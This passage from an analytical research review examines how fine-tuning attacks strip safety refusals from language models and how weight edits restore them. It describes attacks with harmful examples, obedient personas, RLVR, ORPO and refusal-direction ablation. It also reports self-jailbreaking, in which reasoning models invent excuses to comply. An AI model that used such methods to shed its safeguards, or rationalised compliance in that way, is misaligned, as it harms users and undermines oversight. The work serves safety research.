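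Accidental forgetting can also look like a reversal. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining at that point on half of the old questions restored nearly perfect accuracy on the other half, so the model had retained the facts.

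Those 150 steps changed the weights in almost the same space as the earlier question training. This overlap doesn't show whether the changes had the same or opposite directions, but the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the new training first undid the old task's "alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to that task. Nobody had designed the new questions to oppose the old ones, so evidence that fine-tuning cancels an earlier update doesn't show that the cancellation required harmful content.

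### Does safety return faster than it was learned?

Zheng and colleagues also lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0% with ten examples that taught it an obedient persona. Ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples and then used a single refusal to reverse the damage. It reduced attack success from 95.5% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral, and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen. One refusal was also enough after 1,000 harmful examples.

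All three models ended up safer than they had been before the attack, so training on the refusal may have taught them to refuse more generally as well as restoring what they had lost. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, but such tasks are a weak test of whether a model now refuses borderline requests. The experiments also need a baseline that tests whether a pretrained model with only instruction training can learn to refuse from the same one or ten examples. If it can, quick recovery would not be evidence that the original safety training survived the attack.

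*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares relearning with learning from scratch, using an artificial grammar. After moderate fine-tuning, the network relearned most levels of the deleted rules faster than a network starting from random weights learned them. Longer fine-tuning removed this advantage. Relearning can therefore be a sign that something survived, but only if it is faster than the original learning.

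Zhang and colleagues explain the one-example repair by arguing that safety gradients occupy few directions and are nearly opposite to harmful gradients. Neither property is good evidence that the attack reversed safety training. Suppose a model can open its reply in only two ways, refusing with probability $p$ or complying with probability $1-p$. The gradients on the two scores are

$$(p-1,\;1-p)\ \text{for a refusal}, \qquad (p,\;-p)\ \text{for compliance}.$$

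They are exactly opposite, regardless of the model's history. The small number of directions is also partly inevitable, because a weight matrix's gradient on one example is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token, and a short refusal has few tokens.

Guo and colleagues restored refusals without any training by starting each reply with an apology. In two safety-trained Llama models damaged by fine-tuning on Alpaca, this cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. This is consistent with fine-tuning overriding refusal rather than erasing it, though a model that was only pretrained might also continue an apology with a refusal. They also restored 96.9% of the refusal margin by copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model. Only the conversion to token scores comes after that layer, so the copy was almost bound to work and doesn't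 show where the damage began.

Recovery is sometimes harder. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that most fine-tuning methods had limited success realigning Gemma 2, except after one kind of misalignment training. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) found that safety training quickly made models safer again but also made them forget useful examples they had recently learned.

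### A theory of the reversal

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how each training step changes a model's safety. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{y\,:\,(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of prompts paired with acceptable answers.

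The idea is easiest to see if each answer is just one opening token. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability of a safe opening and $\pi^- = 1-\pi^+$ that of an unsafe one. Let $\tilde\pi^+$ describe how the model divides its safe answers among the safe openings, and $\tilde\pi^-$ do the same for the unsafe ones. If $p$ is the distribution of openings in the training data and $\eta$ the learning rate, one small step changes the score by approximately

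$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\left[(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)^\top p \;-\; \pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_j(\tilde\pi_j^-)^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive if the training data resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. This version uses an identity kernel, so training on one opening directly changes only that opening's score. The full theory sums effects over all token positions and uses a kernel $K$ to describe how training on one token affects others.

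Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers divide evenly between two openings. If every refusal starts the same way, the rebound force is

$$-0.9(1^2) + 0.1(0.5^2+0.5^2) = -0.85.$$

With two equally likely refusal openings, it is

$$-0.9(0.5^2+0.5^2) + 0.1(0.5^2+0.5^2) = -0.40.$$

Each training step lowers every opening's score in proportion to its current probability and raises the scores of openings in the training data. In relative units, the score of a single refusal opening with probability 0.9 falls by 0.9, while the scores of two refusal openings with probability 0.45 each fall by only 0.45. Harmful data split evenly between two unsafe openings raises each one's score by 0.5, less 0.05 for its own current probability. Refusal scores therefore fall relative to unsafe ones by 1.35 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so the model with uniform refusals starts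 losing safety 1.5 times as fast.

Varied wording helps only if the model treats the refusals as different, so two ways of apologising may offer little more protection than one. For example, if training on either refusal opening changed the other's score 80% as much as its own, the second rebound force would be −0.76 instead of −0.40.

The formula for the rebound force doesn't include the pretrained state, so the force doesn't point towards that state, despite its name. If the training data matched the model's current answers exactly, the driving force would cancel the rebound force and nothing would change. The theory can therefore explain quick reversal without the elasticity that Ji and colleagues propose. A stronger rebound force also doesn't always make safety fall faster. At $\pi^+ = 0.99$ with a single refusal opening, the force is −0.985, but $\pi^+\pi^-$ is only 0.0099, so the score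 initially falls about an eighth as fast as it does at 0.9.

Huang, Chen and Dong tested the prediction about uniform refusals on pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with brief instruction training. They taught the models to refuse using one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, refusals written by another model, or those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Safety started at the same level but fell faster when the refusals were less varied, whether the models were later fine-tuned on harmful data or on Alpaca. This fits the theory, but the model-written refusals also differed from the stock sentences in content. The models were tested on the same set of harmful prompts used in training, so the results may not carry over to new requests.

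### What earlier training leaves behind

The theory also predicts that a model can lose its safe behaviour but keep a trace that makes it easier to relearn. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting value, and then on the safe answers again. Models that had received more safety training in the first stage became safe again faster. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews, and with misaligned advice, so the effect isn't limited to safety. The team found this trend in every model it tested.

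They also measured how much probability Gemma-2-2B still assigned to the earlier training data after the reversal. The table gives the average log-probability per token over three runs, where values closer to zero mean higher probability.

| Earlier training data | Before this training | 128 steps, then reversal | 256 steps, then reversal | 512 steps, then reversal | 1,024 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
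| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The typical probability per token of the safe answers rose from about 0.25 to 0.35, even though the model was no safer than at the start. Part of the rise may come from the reversal training. A model that trains on negative reviews also learns what film reviews look like, which should make positive reviews more probable. The steady increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence of a trace, although models that had more of the first training may also have needed a longer reversal.

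These figures and the faster relearning are evidence against full erasure. If the reversal had returned the model to its state before safety training, the safe answers would be no more probable than they were then, and relearning them would take as long as it did the first time.

But the trace fits both targeted reversal and override. Huang, Chen and Dong split a small change in the model's answers into two parts:

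$$\Delta\pi = \Delta\pi^+(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-) + \left(\pi^+\Delta\tilde\pi^+ + \pi^-\Delta\tilde\pi^-\right).$$

The first part changes how often the model refuses, and the second changes the wording of its refusals and unsafe answers without affecting the alignment score. Suppose safety training taught a model both to refuse often and to use a particular apology. Harmful fine-tuning could specifically reverse the weight changes that made it refuse often, but leave a trace of safety training: the apology would still be the most likely wording when the model did, rarely, refuse. Alternatively, the refusal mechanism could remain intact while a stronger signal for compliance outweighs it, which would leave the same wording and could make relearning just as fast.

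The probabilities also cover every token of the safe answers, which another model wrote, so part of the trace may be that model's style. Finding that the attacked model still recognised harm would not settle the question either, because the pretrained model could already largely do so. A more informative experiment would take models with matched safety scores, like those in this study, and test whether harmful prompts still produce the refusal signal inside them before any retraining.

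## Do different fine-tuning attacks cause the same internal damage?

Attacking the same aligned model with several methods can produce models with matched safety scores. If these models differ internally, no single explanation will fit every attack, and a repair that works after one attack may fail after another. Several teams have compared such models and found clear differences, although some probably reflect how heavily each method trained the model.

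### Harmful examples and an obedient persona

In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), Leong, Cheng and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by training one copy on ten harmful requests with compliant answers and another on ten examples of an absolutely obedient persona, none openly harmful. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. To compare the models' internals, they chose saved versions whose scores were as close as possible.

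They divide refusal into three stages. First the model recognises harm and turns it into a refusal signal, then it opens its reply with a refusal, and finally it completes that refusal without adding anything harmful. To trace the first stage in the aligned model, they patched activations from harmful requests into nearly identical harmless ones, such as a request to make a pie instead of a bomb. Information about the harmful words reached the end of the prompt at around layer 14 of 32 and became a refusal signal in the layers after that.

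The team then built a probe from the difference between the aligned model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, and applied it to the attacked models. The probe worked well in the aligned model from layer 14 through the last layer. It also worked at layer 14 in the model trained on harmful examples, but its accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19. It worked about as well in the model with the obedient persona as in the aligned model.

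Leong and colleagues conclude that training on harmful examples disrupts the harm signal in the upper layers and that persona training does not. But a probe with a fixed direction also fails if the signal is still present but has changed direction. That happened in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, where newly trained probes still separated the prompts almost perfectly. Training a new probe on the upper layers of the attacked Llama-2 would show whether the information was gone. Without that test, it is safer to conclude only that later layers would receive less of the signal if they still read it along the old direction.

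Training on harmful examples also moved the hidden vectors of harmful prompts much further than those of harmless ones, while persona training moved both by about the same amount. The team infers that persona training shifts representations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't establish this, because moving every prompt equally far along that direction would also produce them. The probe's steady accuracy is better evidence, since it includes a measure that depends on a fixed threshold. A simple explanation for the difference between the attacks is that only one of the two datasets contained harmful requests, so only that one directly trained the model to process them differently.

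Both attacks changed the opening of the reply. After harmful examples, the logit for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 on average and the logit for "Here" rose by 3.7. After persona training, the changes were −5.1 and +4.5. A change in the gap between two logits multiplies the odds by its exponential, so the typical odds of "Here" over "Sorry" rose by a factor of

$$e^{14.0} \approx 1{,}200{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{9.6} \approx 15{,}000$$

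respectively. Some of the other changes look like traces of the training data. The biggest gain after harmful examples was for "1", which opens a numbered list.

The logit lens shows which layers contributed directly to these changes. In both models, the last MLP layer contributed most, mainly by raising the scores of compliant openings, and attention layers after layer 23 also shifted the scores toward compliance. Only training on the harmful examples also weakened the MLPs' support for refusal in roughly layers 18 to 23, where the probe began to fail. The persona attack therefore looks like override, because the harm signal stayed intact while late layers favoured compliance. Training on the harmful examples seems to have combined override with a weaker refusal signal, which could be a partial reversal. The logit lens misses indirect effects, such as an early layer changing the input to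 a later one.

To test the third stage, the team started each reply with part of a refusal written by the aligned model. Even a 50-token opening only cut the attacked models' unsafe replies by about half. A system prompt that encouraged safe behaviour helped only a little. The persona model was generally worse at completing refusals, although it kept more of its ability to recognise harm, so neither attack was milder in every respect. Guo and colleagues had more success starting replies with an apology in models that had undergone harmless fine-tuning.

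All of these results come from a single model. In the newer models that Lee, Lee and colleagues attacked, the probe often still ranked the prompts well, but its threshold no longer classified them correctly. The threshold worked less well the further the scores had moved (a rank correlation of −0.80).

### Imitation, reward and removing the refusal direction

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) applied three attacks to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the method of attack instead of the kind of example. In harmful SFT, the model imitates written answers to harmful requests. In harmful RLVR, it sees only the requests and writes its own answers, and a judge model rewards the ones that violate a safety policy most. The third attack edits the weights, without training, so that they can no longer write along the refusal direction. All three brought harmfulness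 close to the maximum of 5.

The attacks differed in whether they left the models able to identify harm when asked. For each harmful request, the researchers had the model rate how far it violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. They read the ratings from the probabilities of the answer options, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the result. After RLVR, both Qwen and Llama gave about the same ratings as their aligned versions. After SFT, the ratings collapsed in both. Removing the refusal direction lowered them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

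Representations followed a similar pattern. Kabir and Tiganj compared each attacked model with its aligned version layer by layer, using CKA and a related measure based on the distances between pairs of prompts. The RLVR models stayed closest to their aligned versions and diverged mainly in the later layers, while the SFT models changed most, throughout the network. Removing the refusal direction changed Qwen mostly in its deeper layers but Llama in much earlier ones. High CKA doesn't mean that refusal is intact.

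They also tested whether a reminder could bring refusals back. Before answering, they had the model consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant would refuse it. The table gives harmfulness scores without and with this reminder, from the paper's April 2026 version and a revised version.

| Model | Attack | April 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 4.99 → 1.53 | 5.00 → 1.00 |
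| | SFT | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLVR | 4.98 → 2.56 | 5.00 → 2.70 |
| | SFT | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Both versions describe the effect on SFT models as negligible, which is true for Qwen. But in the revised figures for Llama, the reminder worked slightly better after SFT than after RLVR, so the contrast between the two attacks is well supported only in Qwen.

The repair test comes closest to showing what each attack did to refusal. Let $v$ be the aligned model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $\alpha = h^\top v$ be the component of a hidden vector $h$ along it. For each prompt, the researchers moved the attacked model's vector towards the aligned model's value:

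$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha_{\text{attacked}})\,v.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the component returns exactly to its old value and everything else stays the same. The reported result is the best from the range of strengths and layers tried. In both model families, the repair worked well after removal of the refusal direction, partly after RLVR, and essentially not at all after SFT.

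Restoring the component was almost certain to work in the first case, because the attack had deleted exactly this component and had not edited the weights that read it. The RLVR result is more informative. RLVR had preserved much more of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along $v$ than SFT had, but restoring the rest of the gap brought back only some refusals. RLVR must also have changed something else, perhaps how later layers respond to this component or how strongly other signals favour compliance, which is closer to override than to reversal.

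RLVR also had broad effects. Models trained on a handful of requests from one category of harm averaged about 4.6 across 16 categories, though the model trained on privacy violations generalised less. The trained models' representations were more similar to one another than to the aligned model's. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this as convergence on a shared unsafe arrangement, but RLVR could cause similar changes whatever it rewards. A model trained by RLVR on a harmless goal would be a useful control.

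The RLVR models also accepted impossible requests too readily. Their responses described unavailable actions as completed and included made-up facts about things that don't exist. Further training corrected much of this without making the models safe again. RLVR had apparently weakened several kinds of refusal together, though later training could restore one alone. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have separate directions with overlapping effects.

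### Is the damage due to the attack or to heavy training?

Harmful SFT did far more general damage than the other two attacks. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.3% to 9.1%. Llama's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 42.4% after harmful SFT, but only to 69.7% after RLVR. A model this damaged may rate requests badly because it can no longer interpret the rating task, and may ignore a safety reminder because it follows instructions less well. Its representations would also change a lot for reasons unrelated to refusal.

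Other harmful SFT attacks have removed refusals without this collapse. In *Safety at One Shot*, for example, Llama lost most of its refusals but hardly any accuracy in mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues also partly repaired Qwen after SFT with a method like Kabir and Tiganj's, although the repaired model also refused many harmless prompts. The broad, irreparable damage that Kabir and Tiganj attribute to SFT may therefore be due to the strength of their training.

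Over the course of training, the SFT models lost more capability as they became more harmful, while the RLVR models kept most of theirs. This supports a real difference between the methods, since RLVR reinforces answers the model already produces, while SFT trains it to imitate someone else's. A fair internal comparison would still need an SFT model that complies with harmful requests as often as the RLVR model and has kept a similar share of its mathematical ability.

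Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with removing the refusal direction in three instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models. The fine-tuning data was mostly harmless text, with a small share of harmful examples written with jailbreak phrases. Fine-tuning reduced refusals more in three of the six models, and removing the direction reduced them more in the other three. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 24.9% after fine-tuning and to 9.9% after removal of the direction.

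Fine-tuning reduced general abilities much more than removing the direction did, with an average loss of 13.4% compared with 2.2%. Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but was 80.3 after the direction was removed. Fine-tuning also raised the share of Llama's meeting summaries with factual errors from 54.7% to 96.7%, while removing the direction lowered it to 43.3%.

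This comparison is also confounded, because the harmless text came from a task of continuing passages from books, which could easily make a model worse at following instructions. Halloran did not train a model on that text alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage came from the harmful examples. It also measured only behaviour, so it provides no direct evidence about what changed inside the model.

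Two of the results bear on the mechanism. Removing a single refusal direction cut refusals in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B from 99.4% to 38.7%, but only from 81.2% to 70.6% in the reasoning version of the same size. Winninger had found that this edit works poorly on larger Qwen 3 models, and Halloran's result suggests that training for long reasoning is part of the reason. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also restored some refusals in every model whose refusal direction Halloran had removed, whereas it usually reduces refusals in an aligned model. The edit probably leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place, so further training can reconnect it, although any refusals in the instruction data would also contribute to the recovery.

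### The same objective can weaken safety or protect it

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* compares six training methods, both for removing safety from four models and for restoring it afterwards. The most effective at removing it was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation with a preference between two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

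Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. DPO uses a preference term without the imitation term. It was the best method for restoring safety, but it somewhat reduced general ability.

Gemma 2 resisted every method except ORPO. The team used the logit lens to compare the aligned model with versions attacked by LoRA, DPO and ORPO. In the aligned model, words of apology dominated from layer 27 to layer 42, and they remained after supervised training with LoRA. After DPO, hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced them. After ORPO, harmful words appeared from layer 30 onwards. The team concludes that ORPO had overwritten the refusal mechanism, while DPO had only suppressed it.

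One prompt is weak evidence for this. LoRA and DPO also failed to make Gemma 2 unsafe, so comparing them with a successful attack doesn't show that two successful attacks cause different damage. Any model about to give a harmful answer would be expected to have harmful words in its late layers, and a suppressed refusal signal could still exist alongside them.

Another result from the same work suggests that the training data can matter more than the attack method. After successful attacks, different models gave unsafe answers in much the same categories of request, and methods of similar strength produced similar patterns, which the team attributes to the content of the training data. The team also alternated ORPO attacks and repairs on Llama-3.1-8B for five rounds. The attacks tended to become less effective and the repairs less complete. If each round had exactly reversed the one before,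 the scores would have repeated, so some of each change must have stayed in the weights.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data from mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity using six training objectives, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak. Vulnerability was similar for all six objectives after small amounts of training, but rose fastest under SFT and DPO as training continued. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, ORPO gave an attack success rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts.

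ORPO was therefore the strongest attack in one comparison and among the safest choices in the other. The attackers marked harmful answers as preferred, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues marked unsafe answers as rejected. An objective's effect on safety is hard to predict without knowing which answers are preferred. The six methods also didn't use quite the same information, because ordinary SFT included no unsafe answers to avoid. DPO did include them and still made models more vulnerable, so the extra information can't be the whole explanation.

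The differences are also smaller than the sharp divergence the paper describes. Averaged over all amounts of training, attack success on three of the four datasets varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between objectives, less than the margin of error on each figure. On the fourth, mathematics, it ranged from 6.8% for ORPO to 11.5% for training with a penalty on departures from the original model, which was supposed to protect safety. Averaging may hide a divergence that appears only after long training. The paper describes its work as empirical and its explanations of the mechanism as hypotheses.

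### When harmless data makes a model more compliant

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove refusals while barely changing how the model represents harm, much as the obedient persona did. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and projected its activations for harmful prompts onto two directions. The compliance direction runs from the average activation during refusals to the average during harmful answers. The harm direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the projection onto the compliance direction rose strongly from the middle layers onwards, while the projection onto the harm direction barely changed.

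The two directions come from different parts of the text, so distances along them may not be comparable. A plot of the prompts' representations gives better support, because harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate. The team also used the compliance direction to score training examples before fine-tuning. Examples with high scores damaged safety more than those with low scores, so the direction helps predict which examples cause the damage as well as describing the result.

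Reasoning models can also reason their way into complying with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models trained to reason at length on harmless problems in mathematics, science or code. Attack success rates were below 5% before this training and 60 to 95% after it, though the threshold for success was low, at 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. The reasoning models still correctly classified 95 to 99% of the same prompts as unsafe when asked whether they were safe.

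In roughly 20 to 60% of the successful attacks, the model made up an excuse for complying in its written reasoning. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model's reasoning also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal.

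They examined one such model, s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. At the last token of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, its activations already pointed towards compliance, while the original model's pointed away. On average, an excuse in its reasoning then raised the compliance projection by 3.1 and lowered the projection for perceived harm by 2.9. When the researchers regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the compliance projection changed by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm projection by 0.1. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm just after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

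The comparison keeps the preceding text the same, so it is good evidence that the excuse itself causes the shift. It is weaker evidence that the model's perception of harm has been damaged. A request does look less harmful when it comes from a security tester, and the model may be treating the excuse it invented as something the user said. In that case, the fault is that the model invents the excuse and accepts it.

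Yong and Bach contrast this failure with catastrophic forgetting, because the models can still identify the requests as harmful. But a pretrained model can already separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a model could keep that ability even if it had forgotten to act on it. The increase in compliance before any reasoning is also consistent with ordinary forgetting. When the researchers added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe replies still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. Its compliance projection also fell, so the extra examples seem to have made the model less likely to act on its excuses without stopping it from producing them.

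## Can safety be restored by putting a few parameters back?

Researchers can restore refusals without retraining by editing a damaged model's weights directly. If a small edit is enough, the rest of the network must still be able to support refusal. A successful edit is much weaker evidence of which weights the damage changed, because an edit that pushes the model strongly enough towards refusing may work wherever the damage is. Many of the tests also used models that had lost safety through harmless training rather than a deliberate attack.

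### Adding a safety vector

One repair adds a multiple of a safety vector, which is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned counterpart:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{attacked}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}).$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the first controlling refusal and the second a new task. The aligned model is at $(4, 0)$, the unaligned one at $(0, 1)$ and the attacked one at $(1, 5)$. The safety vector is the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones, or $(4, -1)$. Adding $\lambda$ times this vector to the attacked model gives a repaired model at $(1 + 4\lambda,\ 5 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.75$ it reaches $(4, 4.25)$, which restores the original strength of refusal for a small loss on the task. With $\lambda = 1.5$ it reaches $(7, 3.5)$, where refusal is much stronger than in the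 aligned model and the task has lost 30% of its strength. Adding the same vector to the aligned model would also strengthen its refusal.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call this method RESTA. Subtracting the pretrained model from the chat model would also capture instruction training, so they instead subtracted an unaligned model, which they made by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests. They added half of the resulting safety vector to copies of the chat model that had been fine-tuned on harmless instructions, code or mathematics. This reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 33.6% to 13.2% in models trained with LoRA, and from 22.2% to 4.7% in fully fine-tuned models. The original chat model's rate was 2.2%. Task scores dropped by about 2.4% in the LoRA models and 0.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones.

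RESTA assumes that fine-tuning adds a task update and subtracts some multiple of the safety vector, the simplest form of targeted reversal. The repair doesn't test this assumption, because adding the vector could produce refusals even if fine-tuning had never subtracted it. A deliberate attack would be a trickier test, because if the attacked model itself served as the unaligned model, $\lambda = 1$ would give back the aligned model exactly, along with all its old limitations on the new task.

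The repair also depends on where the vector comes from. Paramkusham trained a safety adapter on preferred answers from a general dialogue dataset and added half of it to small models adapted to medicine, law or finance. Attack success in the safety-aligned models rose by 0.013 on average, though they had lost little safety to begin with. An earlier version of that experiment shows how easily a merge can go wrong. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and merging the factors separately gives

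$$(B_d + \lambda B_s)(A_d + \lambda A_s) = B_dA_d + \lambda(B_dA_s + B_sA_d) + \lambda^2 B_sA_s,$$

where $d$ marks the domain adapter and $s$ the safety adapter. With $\lambda = 0.5$, only a quarter of the safety update survives, alongside two cross terms that belong to neither adapter.

### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the fine-tuning update but filter it. For each adapted matrix they compute $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, usually from the public chat and pretrained models, and build

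$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

The method compares the update $\Delta W$ with its filtered version $C\,\Delta W$. If the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold, it replaces the original update with the filtered one.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, it answered 45.5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Filtering about 11% of the adapted matrices cut that share to 8.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its adapted matrices filtered, which cut its share from 20.6% to 10.3%. Summary quality barely changed in either model. The method also worked after training on harmless Alpaca data, where it cut Llama-2's share from 86.7% to 6.7%.

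After a purely harmful attack, Hsu and colleagues filtered every adapted matrix. Llama-2's harmfulness score fell from 4.66 to 1.055 out of 5, and it scored 6.34 out of 10 for general helpfulness. The untouched model had scored 1.058 and 6.31. This close match suggests that filtering had removed nearly the whole update. The formula makes this likely, because $C$ is not a true projection and can shrink whatever it multiplies. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $V$, then $C$ multiplies a vector's length by at most $\sigma_1^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which is no more than $\sigma_1$. With $\sigma_1 = 0.1$, the update would lose at least 90% of its length, whatever its direction.

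By contrast, the exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, is the identity and changes nothing when $V$ is square and invertible. Llama-2's query and value matrices are square, yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projection lowered harmfulness to 1.18, so numerical error or some further step must be responsible.

The cosine test also gives an update and its exact opposite the same score, so an attack that subtracted $V$ itself would get a perfect score on the exact version of the test. Safe LoRA can't detect a complete reversal of the safety update, and its success is not evidence that one took place. A useful control would replace $V$ with random numbers of the same size. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from shrinking the update.

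### Merging selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same cosine to choose layers, but then blend each chosen update with one from a safe model:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

The safe model is the aligned model after extra training on refusals, so the merge adds new safety training as well as removing part of the fine-tuning. It covered between 28 and 34 LoRA layers per model. All the damage in the experiments came from fine-tuning on harmless data.

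The repaired models often ended up safer than they had started. Qwen-2-7B-Instruct originally gave harmful answers to 18.2% of one set of requests. The rate rose to 25.3% after training on school mathematics and fell to 8.2% after the merge. Only 7.1 points of that 17.1-point fall came from undoing the damage. The other 10 points are additional safety, most likely from the extra refusal training.

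The choice of layers seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Euclidean distance, harmful answers fell from 28.3% to 17.4%, but accuracy in mathematics also fell, from 78.2% to 42.1%. Choosing by cosine similarity gave 8.8% harmful answers and 78.5% accuracy. This shows that cosine similarity is a better guide to which layers researchers can safely overwrite, but not that the model lost its safety in those layers. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen layers would have been helpful.

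### Deleting or disturbing weights

Pruning tries to remove what the attack added. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, run harmful examples through the attacked model and score each weight $w_j$ by

$$|w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

averaged over the examples, where $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. The table shows the result for a Llama-2-7B model that had trained on sentiment labels with 20% harmful examples mixed in.

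| Share of weights removed | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

Even the largest cut left the model giving harmful answers more than half the time, partly because its original safety training was weak. After training on sentiment labels alone, the same model gave harmful answers 52.3% of the time, and pruning didn't improve on that (52.9%). So pruning mainly reduced the additional harm from the attack, which is some evidence that it removed things the attack had added.

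The evidence that the pruning method found specifically harmful weights is weak. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless data, harmful answers averaged 68.5%, compared with 67.4% using harmful data. Without any data, the score is just the size of the weight, and pruning on that basis still reduced harmful answers to 72.1%. Large weights matter for almost everything a model does, and removing some of them may disrupt newly learned harmful answers first.

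Neuron-level realignment is similar to Antidote, but it resets selected neurons to values from a safe model instead of setting weights to zero. This approach is plausible because Chen and colleagues restored most safety through a small set of neurons, though other sets might work equally well.

Adding random noise can also reduce harmful answers. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to a model that had been trained on mathematics with 10% harmful examples. Harmful answers became rarer, but the model's accuracy in mathematics fell too, reaching 0.7% at the highest noise level. Peng and colleagues had found that noise makes aligned models stop refusing, but they counted missing refusal phrases, whereas Wang and colleagues counted harmful content. A model that writes nonsense can do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

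Panacea replaces the random noise with a perturbation in the direction that most increases the loss $h$ on harmful answers:

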